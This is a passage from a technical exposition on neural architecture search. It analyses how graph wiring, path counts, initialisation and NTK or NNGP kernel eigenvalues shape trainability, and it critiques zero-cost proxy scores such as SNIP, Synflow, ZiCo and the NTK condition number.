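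Gradient size also depends on the number of paths. In very wide layers, the squared derivative of the output with respect to the weights on one connection is proportional to the number of paths through that connection. Summing these path counts over all connections gives the total length of all paths, so the squared gradient norm is proportional to that total. The fully connected ten-node graph has 256 paths with an average of five connections each, for a total of 1,280, while a ten-node chain has a total of 9. The gradient norm is therefore about 12 times as large in the dense graph, even before the loss is considered. A score based on the raw gradient norm may mostly measure how dense the graph is.

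### Adding, averaging and normalising

How a node combines its inputs matters as much as how many it has. For $k$ inputs of equal size, the squared length changes as follows:

| Rule at the node | Independent inputs | Identical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | multiplied by $k$ | multiplied by $k^2$ |
| Average | divided by $k$ | unchanged |
| Sum divided by $\sqrt{k}$ | unchanged | multiplied by $k$ |

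Averaging a node's inputs shrinks the signal too much when the inputs are independent. In the fully connected ten-node graph, the expected squared length at the last node is 256 if every node sums its inputs, but about 0.04 if every node averages them. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the node's number of inputs, keeps it at 1.

The column for identical inputs matters because of skip connections. Two paths that consist only of copies deliver the same vector, so their lengths add before squaring. The NAS-Bench-201 cell made only of copies has four paths and multiplies its input by four, so the squared length grows 16-fold. Counting paths would predict only fourfold growth, because it is exact only when different paths carry independent signals.

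Normalisation layers stop the growth from compounding because they reset the signal to variance 1. If every node of the ten-node graph ends with such a layer, the last node adds nine signals of unit size, so its sum has a squared length of about 9 before it is normalised. The number of paths leading to those nine signals no longer affects the size. The random networks of Xie and colleagues have batch normalisation in every node, which may be one reason they all converged.

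In *AutoInit*, Bingham and Miikkulainen (2021) measured this effect in residual networks. With He initialisation, the variance rises wherever a skip connection meets the branch it bypasses, and it grows exponentially with depth. Batch normalisation brings the variance back to 1, so training is stable. Without it, the signals in an 812-layer network grow beyond the range of the computer's number format.

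### From similar outputs to slow training

Even if the signal's size is under control, the wiring still determines how similar the outputs for different inputs become. In *Deep Architecture Connectivity Matters for Its Convergence*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) use this similarity to derive a bound on training speed. They measure it with the NNGP kernel, a matrix $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the features that a very wide random network produces for training inputs $i$ and $j$.

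Their theorem concerns gradient descent on the squared error. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate $\eta$ small enough, the distance between the labels $y$ and the outputs $u(k)$ after $k$ steps satisfies

$$\|y - u(k)\|^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{\eta\,\lambda_{\min}(K)}{2}\Big)^{k}\, \|y - u(0)\|^2$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel. A larger eigenvalue guarantees a faster fall in the error. The reason is easiest to see with two inputs. If both have squared length $a$ and inner product $b$, the eigenvalues are $a + b$ and $a - b$. The smaller one is close to zero when the network gives both inputs nearly the same features, and training then takes a long time to give them different labels.

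With more inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of the whole matrix can't exceed the smallest eigenvalue for any pair. It is therefore enough to follow one pair through the graph to get an upper bound. A weighted ReLU layer with He initialisation changes the correlation $c$ between two signals to

$$h(c) = \frac{2c\,\arcsin c + 2\sqrt{1 - c^2} + \pi c}{2\pi}$$

Starting from 0.5, one layer gives 0.609, two give 0.684 and three give 0.738. A copy leaves the correlation unchanged. For a graph with $P$ paths from input to output and $d_p$ weighted operations on path $p$, Chen and colleagues arrive at

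$$\lambda_{\min}(K) \le \min_{i \ne j}\Big(P - \sum_{p=1}^{P} h^{d_p}(c_{ij})\Big)$$

where $h^{d_p}$ means applying $h$ repeatedly, $d_p$ times. Each path adds 1 to the bound and subtracts the similarity that it leaves between the two inputs. Many paths raise the bound, and long paths contribute less than short ones.

### Three small graphs

Three graphs on nodes 0 to 3 illustrate the rule. Each has three weighted connections, so all three have the same number of parameters.

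- The chain runs 0→1→2→3 with a weighted operation at every step.
- In the parallel graph, nodes 1 and 2 hold copies of the input, and nodes 0, 1 and 2 each feed node 3 through their own weighted connection.
- The mixed graph has weighted connections 0→1, 0→2 and 2→3, and copies along 1→2, 1→3 and 0→3. Its four paths have 0, 1, 2 and 2 weighted operations.

For two inputs with correlation 0.5, the bounds are:

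$$\text{chain: } 1 - 0.738 = 0.26$$

$$\text{parallel: } 3\,(1 - 0.609) = 1.17$$

$$\text{mixed: } 4 - (0.5 + 0.609 + 0.684 + 0.684) = 1.52$$

Chen and colleagues prove that the order is the same for every correlation from 0 up to 1. When they trained the three graphs at the same fixed learning rate, training accuracy rose fastest in the mixed graph and, for most of the early training, slowest in the chain.

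But the three outputs differ in size. Their expected squared lengths are 1, 3 and 4, the numbers of paths, and multiplying an output by a constant multiplies the eigenvalue by the square of that constant. Dividing each bound by the squared length removes this effect:

| Graph | Bound | Output scale | Bound ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Parallel | 1.17 | 3 | 0.39 |
| Mixed | 1.52 | 4 | 0.38 |

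The parallel and mixed graphs swap ranks, and the chain's disadvantage against the mixed graph falls from nearly sixfold to about 1.5-fold. The parallel and mixed graphs also swap at correlations of 0 and 0.9, though the gap between them is always small. Much of the predicted advantage therefore comes from the size of the output.

The theorem's condition on the learning rate also supports using the rescaled value $\lambda_{\min}/P$. For a fixed dataset and number of nodes, the largest learning rate it allows is proportional to $\lambda_{\min}/P^2$. If every graph trains at that limit, the speed depends on $\eta\lambda_{\min}$, and therefore on $(\lambda_{\min}/P)^2$, the square of the rescaled value. Chen and colleagues instead use the same small learning rate for every graph, as the architecture benchmarks do. This favours graphs with large outputs.

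The near-tie between the parallel and mixed graphs is not very reliable. The scales of 3 and 4 are exact if ReLU comes before the linear map, but Chen and colleagues place it after. The signals that meet at a node are therefore never negative and partly reinforce each other, an effect their kernel formula leaves out. Including it for centred inputs gives rescaled bounds of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.27, so even the chain has a higher bound than the parallel graph.

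However, rescaling doesn't remove every difference between wirings, at least for ReLU. Suppose each node of the ten-node graphs divides its sum by the square root of its number of inputs, so that all signals have length 1. Two network inputs with correlation 0.5 then reach the end of a chain with correlation 0.89, and the end of the fully connected graph with correlation 0.72. The short paths in the fully connected graph preserve more of the difference between the two inputs.

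### How far the kernel theory reaches

The theorem guarantees faster training when $\lambda_{\min}$ is large, but the path rule gives only an upper bound on $\lambda_{\min}$. A graph with a high upper bound could still have a tiny $\lambda_{\min}$. The bound also depends on the most similar pair of training inputs, so if two images in the dataset are almost identical, the bound is close to zero for every graph.

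The theorem also requires unrealistically wide layers. One of its conditions is a minimum width that grows as $(NP)^4/\lambda_{\min}^4$ for $N$ training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with a single path ($P = 1$) and $\lambda_{\min} = 1$, that is about $6 \times 10^{18}$ units per layer, ignoring constants. The theorem is therefore better treated as a reason to expect a trend than as a prediction for any real network.

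Using kernels on irregular graphs has some independent support. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) restates a 2016 theorem of Daniely and colleagues for networks with arbitrary wiring. For smooth, bounded activation functions, the theorem guarantees that the similarities in a random network are close to their infinite-width values if the layers are wide enough. The sufficient width grows at least as fast as $4^D$, where $D$ is the number of nonlinear layers on the longest path. For the fully connected ten-node graph, $D = 9$ and this factor alone is 262,144. A version for ReLU requires a width that grows only as $D^2$.

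These results describe the network before training. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* proves that a network on any DAG becomes almost linear in its weights, within a fixed distance of their starting values, as its width grows. Width means the smallest number of inputs to any unit beyond the first layer, though the result still holds if a few units have very few inputs. Near-linearity keeps the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which governs the early training of wide networks, almost constant during training, so a measurement at initialisation stays relevant. In an experiment on a densely connected network with randomly deleted weights, the kernel's change during training shrank with width at close to the predicted rate. But the result assumes a fixed number of layers, and a network that stays near its starting weights learns in a more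 limited way than most practical networks.

### Effective depth and effective width

The path rule is awkward for comparing large numbers of graphs, so Chen and colleagues reduce it to two numbers. Effective depth is the mean number of weighted operations per path, and effective width is the number of paths with at least one such operation, divided by the effective depth:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} d_p, \qquad \bar m = \frac{\#\{p : d_p > 0\}}{\bar d}$$

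Convolutions and fully connected layers count as weighted operations, while copies and pooling don't. The small graphs come out as follows:

| Graph | Weighted operations per path | Effective depth | Effective width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Parallel | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mixed | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |

In the mixed graph, the depth is 5/4 and three paths contain a weighted operation, so the width is 3/1.25 = 2.4. Both numbers depend only on the wiring diagram, so they can't change with the initialisation.

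Effective depth and effective width also leave out much of a network's structure. A 1×1 convolution counts as much as a 3×3 one, although the 3×3 has nine times as many weights. Paths that share most of their connections count as if they were separate. The two numbers aren't independent, because effective width is calculated by dividing by effective depth. Width is therefore undefined for a cell whose connections all copy their input, since its effective depth is zero. Chen and colleagues use the numbers mainly to discard extreme candidates before a search, and don't claim that they can identify the best architecture.

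### Expressivity favours different graphs

The convergence bound favours many short paths, but a graph chosen by this bound alone would have as few weighted operations as possible and could represent very little. *"No Free Lunch" in Neural Architectures?* (Chen, Huang and Wang, 2023) therefore analyses expressivity, speed of convergence and generalisation together, defining generalisation as the gap between training and test performance.

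They reuse the bound on the NNGP kernel for convergence. They also derive a generalisation bound that improves as the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK increases and worsens as the total number of weighted operations over all paths increases. Both bounds favour wide, shallow graphs. They measure expressivity by the curvature of the output, as Poole and colleagues did, and this measure favours deep, narrow graphs. They conclude that no wiring in such a space maximises convergence, generalisation and expressivity together.

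To test this, they trained 729 four-node networks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The networks cover every way of making each of the graph's six connections a weighted operation, a copy or nothing. Deeper graphs tended to fit the training data better, with a Kendall's tau of −0.87 between mean path depth and final training loss. Graphs with more paths tended to reach 50% training accuracy in fewer epochs (tau −0.69). They also tended to generalise better, with a smaller gap between test and training loss, but this correlation was weaker (tau −0.41).

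The conflict between fitting the data well and fitting it fast is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring. Chen, Huang and Wang say the comparison uses a fixed parameter budget, yet the 729 networks have zero to six weighted connections. The graph they identify as the fastest to converge has four paths with a mean depth of 0.25, so it can have only one weighted connection, while the deepest graph has three. Part of the correlation between depth and training loss could therefore come from the number of parameters.

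Their expressivity measure also depends on scale. They take curvature to be one divided by the size of the network's derivative with respect to its input, and their formula for that derivative is proportional to

$$\sum_{p=1}^{P} \exp\Big(-\frac{5\,d_p}{8\,m}\Big)$$

for layers with $m$ units. At $m = 64$ and a depth of 3, the exponential is 0.97, so the sum is almost exactly the number of paths. In wide layers, the formula therefore predicts that expressivity is close to $1/P$, with depth hardly mattering. Dividing the output by a constant would raise this measure without making the network's functions any more complicated.

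They acknowledge that an upper bound on the eigenvalue may not be enough, so they also measured the eigenvalues directly. The smallest NNGP eigenvalue rose with the number of paths (tau 0.79) and fell with mean depth (−0.52). This supports the direction of the path rule but doesn't separate similarity from output size, because both change with the number of paths.

### Repairing the initialisation

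If the size of the signals causes the problem, a better initialisation should fix it without changing the wiring. In the simplest fix, which comes from the path recursion, Chen, Wu and colleagues divide the weight variance by the number of connections entering the node, giving $2/(k n)$ for a node with $k$ inputs. This is equivalent to dividing the sum by $\sqrt{k}$, and it keeps the expected squared length the same at every node.

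They also adjust the learning rate to the graph. For path depths $L_p$, counted in ReLU operations, they propose

$$\eta \propto \Big(\sum_{p=1}^{P} L_p^3\Big)^{-1/2}$$

The fully connected ten-node graph would then need a learning rate about 7.4 times smaller than the ten-node chain. The derivation covers only the first training step on a single example, but it works fairly well in practice. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted rates and the best rates found by grid search was 0.84 across fully connected networks with different wirings and 0.86 across convolutional ones.

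Bingham and Miikkulainen's AutoInit automates the repair for a wider range of layers. Starting from the inputs, it calculates the mean and variance of the signal after every layer and sets each layer's weights so that the layer's output has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a node adds four independent signals of variance 1. The sum has variance 4 and ReLU reduces its mean square to 2, so AutoInit draws the next layer's weights with variance 1/(2·fan-in), a quarter of the He value. The calculation assumes that signals meeting at a node are independent, so, like path counting, it gives the wrong variance when they are copies of one another.

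In experiments without batch normalisation, residual networks with 164 and 812 layers failed to train at any learning rate under He initialisation. With AutoInit, both trained at rates between 0.0001 and 0.05. Only the initialisation had changed, so a score that predicted failure from the exploding signals would have been correct for the He-initialised runs but would have wrongly rejected architectures that can train.

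Some failures are harder to repair. Bingham and Miikkulainen tested 200 random activation functions, each in the same convolutional network. With the default initialisation, 149 of the networks did no better than chance. AutoInit reduced this to 130, and also shifting each function to have mean zero reduced it to 117. These networks differ in their activation functions, not their wiring, but the result suggests that poor scaling can account for a substantial minority of failures and that most have other causes.

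For wiring, the most direct evidence comes from NAS-Bench-201. Chen, Wu and colleagues retrained a random sample of its architectures, giving each its own initialisation and learning rate. Mean test accuracy rose by 0.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.24 on CIFAR-100 and 2.09 on a reduced ImageNet. The gaps between architectures shrank, and their ranking changed more than it does between training runs with different random seeds. The ranking changed most among the top performers.

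This suggests that the benchmark's ranking partly reflects how well each architecture suits one training recipe. But the experiment changed the initialisation and the learning rate together, so we can't tell from it which one mattered. Batch normalisation follows the convolutions in NAS-Bench-201 and cancels the scale of their weights in the forward pass, so the learning rate probably accounts for most of the effect. Chen, Wu and colleagues also list normalisation layers among the cases their learning-rate theory does not cover.

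Rescaling the weights does not change the correlation of 0.89 at the end of the ten-node ReLU chain. Deep Kernel Shaping, a method from Martens and colleagues, also addresses this problem. It extends the size and correlation recursions of Poole and colleagues to arbitrary graphs and tracks the map from input similarity to output similarity through the whole network. In a deep network, this map can become degenerate, so that almost all pairs of inputs end up with nearly the same output similarity. Martens and colleagues argue that the network then trains slowly, generalises poorly, or both.

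The method shifts and rescales the input and output of each activation function until the map has a suitable shape. The adjustment depends on the structure of the whole graph, and the method must also normalise every sum. These changes don't alter the set of functions the network can represent. With them, very deep networks without skip connections or normalisation layers trained about as fast on ImageNet as standard residual networks.

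Martens and colleagues got that result with stronger optimisers than plain gradient descent, such as Shampoo and K-FAC, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature to choose its steps. K-FAC was not enough without the reshaping. The networks also generalised slightly worse than standard ones. So a wiring that badly degrades similarity at initialisation isn't necessarily untrainable. It may only be hard to train with ordinary ReLU units and plain gradient descent.

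## Scores computed from gradients

The gradients of an untrained network depend on its wiring, its initialisation and usually the data, so they can reveal problems that the wiring diagram alone doesn't show. Computing a gradient on one batch of images takes about as long as a training step. Many of the standard scores come from pruning, which deletes unimportant weights from a network. *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) turned several pruning criteria into scores for whole architectures.

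### The gradient norm

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to all the weights $\theta$. After one step of gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$, the loss is approximately

$$L(\theta - \eta g) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\,\|g\|^2$$

A step of gradient descent lowers the loss by about the learning rate times the squared gradient norm. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.04 if the norm is 2 and by about 0.16 if it is 4. This is the argument for ranking networks by gradient norm, with the highest first. Computing the score takes one batch of labelled images, one forward pass and one backward pass.

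The approximation ignores curvature. If the curvature of the loss is at most $C$ in every direction, the guaranteed decrease is $\eta(1 - \eta C/2)\|g\|^2$, which drops to zero when $\eta$ reaches $2/C$. Large gradients and large curvature tend to occur together. For example, if a wide network trains on squared error and its outputs start near zero, multiplying those outputs by ten increases both the squared gradient norm and the curvature about 100-fold. The largest safe learning rate is then about 100 times smaller, and the best guaranteed decrease stays about the same. The larger norm is an advantage only if both versions train at the same small learning rate.

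The gradient norm can also change when the network's function doesn't. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The first layer's gradient becomes 10 times smaller and the second layer's 10 times larger. If both had norm 1, the norm of the whole gradient rises from 1.4 to 10. The network can still represent the same functions, but each training step now makes larger changes to the second layer's smaller weights, so training is more likely to be unstable.

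A network with exploding gradients also gets a high score. In a 50-layer ReLU network without biases, raising the weight variance from 2/fan-in to 2.2/fan-in multiplies the expected squared gradient norm by about 107 for the same error at the output. This is because each weight's gradient is the product of a forward signal and a backward signal, which together pass through the 49 other layers, and each of those layers multiplies the expected square of the product by an extra factor of 1.1. A very small norm is easier to interpret than a large one, because it means the weights will hardly move at ordinary learning rates.

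### Scores from pruning

SNIP, a pruning method from 2019, estimates how much the loss would change if one weight disappeared. Setting $\theta_i$ to zero is a step of $-\theta_i$, so the first-order change in the loss is $-\theta_i g_i$. Abdelfattah and colleagues add up the sizes of these changes over the whole network:

$$\text{SNIP} = \sum_i |\theta_i\, g_i|$$

The SNIP score needs the same labelled batch and the same forward and backward passes as the gradient norm. Multiplying each gradient by its weight solves the rescaling problem, because a rescaling that makes a layer's weights ten times larger also makes its gradients ten times smaller. But the score still depends on the overall scale of the weights. Gebhart, Saxena and Schrater (2021), in *A Unified Paths Perspective for Pruning at Initialization*, rewrite SNIP as a sum over paths through the network and argue that paths with large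 weights influence it too much.

GraSP estimates the effect of deleting a weight on the gradient norm instead of the loss. A small change $\delta$ in the weights changes the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Setting $\theta_i$ to zero therefore changes $\tfrac12\|g\|^2$ by about $-\theta_i (Hg)_i$, and the sum over all weights is

$$\text{GraSP} = -\sum_i \theta_i\,(Hg)_i$$

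A second backward pass computes $Hg$ without constructing the full Hessian, which would be far too large. A positive total means that shrinking all the weights slightly would increase the gradient norm.

The Fisher score applies the same idea to activations. If $z$ is the output of a unit, deleting it changes the loss by about $-z\,\partial L/\partial z$. The score squares this quantity and adds it up over all units:

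$$\text{Fisher} = \sum_z \Big(z\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\Big)^2$$

It needs one labelled batch, one forward pass and one backward pass.

In pruning, these quantities only have to rank the weights or units within one network. The pruning argument doesn't justify using their totals to compare different networks. Abdelfattah and colleagues don't try to explain precisely why each score works and rely on experiments instead.

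### Synflow as a sum over paths

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, designed Synflow to prevent layer collapse, in which a pruning method deletes an entire layer and makes the network untrainable. It uses no images or labels:

1. Replace every weight with its absolute value.
2. Feed in an input consisting entirely of ones.
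3. Add up the outputs to get a number $R$, and compute its derivative with respect to every weight in one backward pass.
4. Multiply each weight by its derivative and add up the results.

Tanaka and colleagues also put the network in evaluation mode, so that batch normalisation uses its stored statistics instead of statistics computed from the artificial input.

All signals are positive or zero, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. In a layered network without biases, $R$ is then a sum over all paths from an input unit to an output unit, and each path contributes the product of the absolute weights along it. Multiplying a weight by its derivative gives the total for the paths that pass through that weight. Every path passes through exactly one weight in each layer, so the weights of any one layer add up to $R$. With $D$ layers,

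$$\text{Synflow} = D\, R = D \sum_{\text{paths } p}\ \prod_{i \in p} |\theta_i|$$

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit has absolute weights of 1 and 2 on its inputs and 3 on its output, and the second has 0.5 and 1 on its inputs and 1 on its output. The four paths contribute 3, 6, 0.5 and 1, for a total of 10.5. The weights in the first layer score 3, 6, 0.5 and 1, and those in the second score 9 and 1.5. Each layer's scores total 10.5, so Synflow is 21.

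The path sum grows quickly with the size of the network. Under He initialisation with Gaussian weights, the mean absolute weight is about $1.13/\sqrt{n}$ for a fan-in of $n$. An extra hidden layer of width $n$ gives each path $n$ ways to continue, so it multiplies the expected path sum by about $1.13\sqrt{n}$, or 9 at width 64. Doubling the width of every hidden layer in a ten-layer network multiplies the expected path sum by about 23. A high Synflow score may therefore reflect little besides the network's size.

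In an irregular graph, paths have different numbers of weighted operations. The score counts each path once for every one of its $d_p$ weighted operations, so $d_p$ replaces $D$ inside the sum. This makes Synflow favour depth even when the number of parameters is fixed. For the chain, parallel and mixed graphs with three weighted connections each, at width 64, the expected scores are about 2,200, 27 and 335, after dividing out a common factor of 64. The chain scores highest, though it was the slowest of the three for most of early training. Favouring depth could still help predict final accuracy, since deeper graphs tended to reach a lower training loss in the experiment with 729 networks.

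Synflow has the same protection as SNIP against rescaling that cancels between layers. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* that multiplying one layer by $c$ and another by $1/c$ leaves the path sum unchanged. But multiplying every weight by 1.1 increases it by a factor of 117 over 50 layers. If the network has batch normalisation after each layer, this larger scale barely affects its outputs in training, so the difference in score would be meaningless.

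Two variants reduce the influence of size or scale. *FreeREA* (2022) introduces LogSynflow, which dampens large gradients with a logarithm before summing the contributions, and averages each score over three initialisations. Gebhart and colleagues use squared weights instead of absolute ones. They derive this from the NTK, which they split into a part that depends on the data and a part, the path kernel, that depends only on paths and weights. One pass with squared weights and an input of ones gives the path kernel's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. With He initialisation, the sum of squared path products doubles with each extra layer, whatever the width. On average, ReLU cancels this doubling by blocking half of the units, but that effect belongs to the data-dependent part of the NTK.

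### Agreement between gradients

The gradient on a batch is an average over images, and the images may pull a weight in different directions. *GradSign* (2021) measures how often they agree. If $g_{ik}$ is the derivative of image $i$'s loss with respect to weight $k$, the score is

$$\text{GradSign} = \sum_k \Big|\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{ik})\Big|$$

With four images, a weight contributes 4 if all the signs agree, 2 if three agree and 0 if they split evenly. The calculation needs labels and a separate gradient for each image, so it takes one backward pass per image, though software can run these in parallel.

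The rationale for comparing gradient signs across images is that each image has its own loss surface. If the minima of these surfaces lie close together, one setting of the weights can fit all the images well. The sign of a gradient shows whether raising or lowering a weight would reduce the loss, so agreement in sign across images suggests that their minima are close. This inference holds only if the minima lie near the initial weights. In *GradAlign for Training-free Model Performance Inference*, Li and Guo (2024) question that assumption and argue from a single training step instead.

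Suppose the total loss of two images has curvature at most $C$, and the learning rate is at most $1/C$. One step then lowers the loss by at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\|g_1 + g_2\|^2 = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2 + 2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|\cos\beta\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between the two gradients. For gradients of length 1, the squared norm is 4 if they point the same way, 2 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. Li and Guo's final formula has a wrong cosine term and relies on an upper limit for the gradient norms where it needs a lower one. The corrected inequality above still supports their conclusion that conflicting gradients slow the first step.

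The first score, GradAlign-I, compares the signs of each image's gradient with the signs of its class's average gradient, then averages the results over classes. Within a class, this equals GradSign divided by the number of images if, for every weight, the average gradient has the same sign as most of the images' gradients. The two calculations are therefore nearly identical, although their justifications differ.

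The second score, GradAlign-II, is the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix $G$ with entries $G_{ij} = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_j)$. The determinant is small when the gradients point in similar directions, so lower values are better.

Larger networks tend to get better scores on GradSign and GradAlign-I but worse ones on GradAlign-II. With 128 images, each weight adds about 9 to GradSign even if the signs are completely random. In GradAlign-II, every diagonal entry of the matrix equals the number of weights, so larger networks tend to get a higher value, which is worse.

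A bad network can also get a nearly perfect GradAlign score. In a very deep network in the ordered phase, all images produce nearly the same signals, so the network can hardly distinguish the classes. But two images with the same label also have nearly the same gradient, so agreement within each class is almost complete.

### ZiCo and the variation between batches

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ZiCo*, compare gradients between batches. For each weight, they divide the mean absolute gradient by its standard deviation. They add up these ratios within each layer, take the logarithm, and add up the layers:

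$$\text{ZiCo} = \sum_{l=1}^{D} \log \sum_{w \in \text{layer } l} \frac{\text{mean}\,|g_w|}{\text{std}\,|g_w|}$$

The score needs only two labelled batches, so computing it takes two forward and two backward passes. Multiplying all of a layer's gradients by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so a network with exploding gradients doesn't automatically score better.

The clearest theorem behind ZiCo concerns linear regression on $N$ inputs of length 1. Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of weight $j$'s gradient over the inputs, and let $G$ be the sum of all squared gradients, which is twice the initial loss. After one step with a learning rate between 0 and $2/N$,

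$$\text{loss} \le \frac{G}{2} - \frac{\eta N^2}{2}\,(2 - \eta N) \sum_j \mu_j^2$$

At $\eta = 1/N$, the right-hand side equals $\tfrac{N}{2}\sum_j \sigma_j^2$. The step can remove the part of the gradient that the inputs share, leaving the part on which they differ. Li, Yang and colleagues print $2 - \eta$ instead of $2 - \eta N$, but their version can give a negative bound on a nonnegative loss and doesn't match their own result for $\eta = 1/N$.

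The analysis also covers two-layer ReLU networks in which only the first layer trains. A smaller standard deviation gives a better bound on training speed. It also lowers the theorem's upper bound on the sharpness of the loss, which earlier work connects to generalisation. The required width grows as $N^6$, where $N$ is the number of training images. For 50,000 images, this is about $10^{28}$ units before other factors.

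The theorem for ReLU networks also assumes that each weight's gradients are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero. The standard deviation in the theorem describes variation between training steps, whereas ZiCo measures variation between batches before training. The theorem also does not use the mean gradient, which is half of the ZiCo formula.

Taking absolute values is another way the score departs from the theory. If a weight has a gradient of +3 on one batch and −3 on the other, its absolute gradients don't vary, so the ratio is infinite unless the software limits it. In the linear theorem, the same weight has a mean gradient of zero and no guaranteed progress. Even when the signs match, a ratio computed from two batches is noisy. Gradients of 2 and 3 give a ratio of 5, while 2.9 and 3 give 59. The logarithm reduces the effect of a few extreme weights.

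ZiCo also depends heavily on depth. A layer of 64 × 64 weights with a typical ratio of 3 adds about 9.4 to the score. Doubling the ratio of every weight in a ten-layer network adds only 6.9, less than one more such layer would add. A deep network can therefore score high without unusually consistent gradients.

### The condition number of the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) contains the inner products between the output gradients of different images. For a network with one output $f$,

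$$\Theta_{ij} = \nabla_\theta f(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

If the entry $\Theta_{ij}$ is large, a step that raises the output for image $i$ also raises it for image $j$. In an extremely wide network, $\Theta$ hardly changes during training, and the errors on the training images follow simple equations. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2020) derives a measure of trainability from these equations.

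For squared error, the training error splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of $\Theta$. After $t$ steps, the part with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ has shrunk to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ of its initial size. The largest stable learning rate is about $2/\lambda_{\max}$, so the slowest part shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-2/\kappa}$ per step, where

$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

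is the condition number. With $\kappa = 100$, it takes about 115 steps to reduce the slowest part to a tenth. With $\kappa = 10{,}000$, it takes about 11,500.

The search method TE-NAS uses $\kappa$ as its trainability score, and lower is better. *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2021), which extends that work, defines the score as an average over batches of training images and random draws of the weights under He initialisation. Computing it requires a separate gradient for each image, but no labels. The paper also adds a generalisation score that uses the kernel to predict the outputs for held-out images.

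Multiplying a network's outputs by a constant multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same factor, so $\kappa$ stays the same. $\kappa$ therefore avoids the effect of output size that distorted the comparison of the chain, parallel and mixed graphs. But the argument for $\kappa$ assumes that every network trains at its own best learning rate, whereas the benchmarks mostly use one rate for all networks.

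Xiao and colleagues work out what happens to $\kappa$ in very deep networks. For fully connected networks with tanh-like functions and $N$ training images, they find:

| Phase | Condition number as depth grows | Predictions on new images | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered ($\chi < 1$) | grows exponentially | keep a useful signal | roughly constant |
| Boundary ($\chi = 1$) | approaches $(N+2)/2$ | signal fades as 1/depth | falls as 1/depth |
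| Chaotic ($\chi > 1$) | approaches 1 | signal fades exponentially | falls exponentially |

Networks in the chaotic phase have the best condition number but generalise worst. A very deep chaotic network can memorise its training images, but its outputs for new images carry almost no information about the labels. Minimising $\kappa$ alone could therefore select networks that fit the training data easily but generalise poorly. Xiao and colleagues conclude that trainability and generalisation conflict in this regime, and leave open whether they also conflict in shallower and narrower networks.

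The boundary value also shows how strongly $\kappa$ depends on the number of images, rising from 33 for a batch of 64 to 25,001 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A $\kappa$ computed on a small batch can therefore at best rank the networks in the same order as the full training set would. The derivation also assumes that the kernel barely changes during training, an assumption that later tests on benchmark networks call into question.

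Some newer scores use the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of gradients of the network's log-probabilities:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)^{\top}\big]$$

The labels $y$ come from the network's own predictions, so the calculation needs no real labels. $F$ has one row per weight and the NTK has one per image, but for squared error they have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a constant factor. VKDNW uses the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues, which is highest when they are all equal. Like a low $\kappa$, a high entropy indicates that the eigenvalues are similar in size, but it depends on more of the spectrum than the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

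*Bayesian Optimization in Sequence-to-Architecture Latent Space for Zero-Shot NAS* (Týbl and Neumann, 2026) computes VKDNW with one forward and one backward pass on random input. The paper combines several scores into one number and limits the parameter count during the search, which would otherwise drift towards larger networks. A search guided by VKDNW alone produced a network that reached 77.2% on ImageNet, compared with 81.5% for the combined score.

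The requirements of these scores differ more in data than in computation:

| Score | Data | Labels | Passes | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, SNIP, Fisher | one batch | yes | one forward, one backward | higher |
| GraSP | one batch | yes | one forward, two backward | higher |
| Synflow | input of ones | no | one forward, one backward | higher |
| GradSign, GradAlign-I | one batch | yes | one backward per image | higher |
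| GradAlign-II | one batch | yes | one backward per image | lower |
| ZiCo | two batches | yes | two forward, two backward | higher |
| NTK condition number | one batch | no | one backward per image | lower |
| VKDNW | random input | no | one forward, one backward | higher |

### The kernel's trace and generalisation bounds

The trace of the NTK is the sum of its eigenvalues, and also the sum of the squared gradient norms of the output over all images. Shu, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *NASI*, search for architectures with a large trace under a constraint. Shu, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying and Boosting Gradient-Based Training-Free Neural Architecture Search*, then connect the trace to the gradient norm, SNIP and GraSP. They define

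$$T = \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Theta)/N}$$

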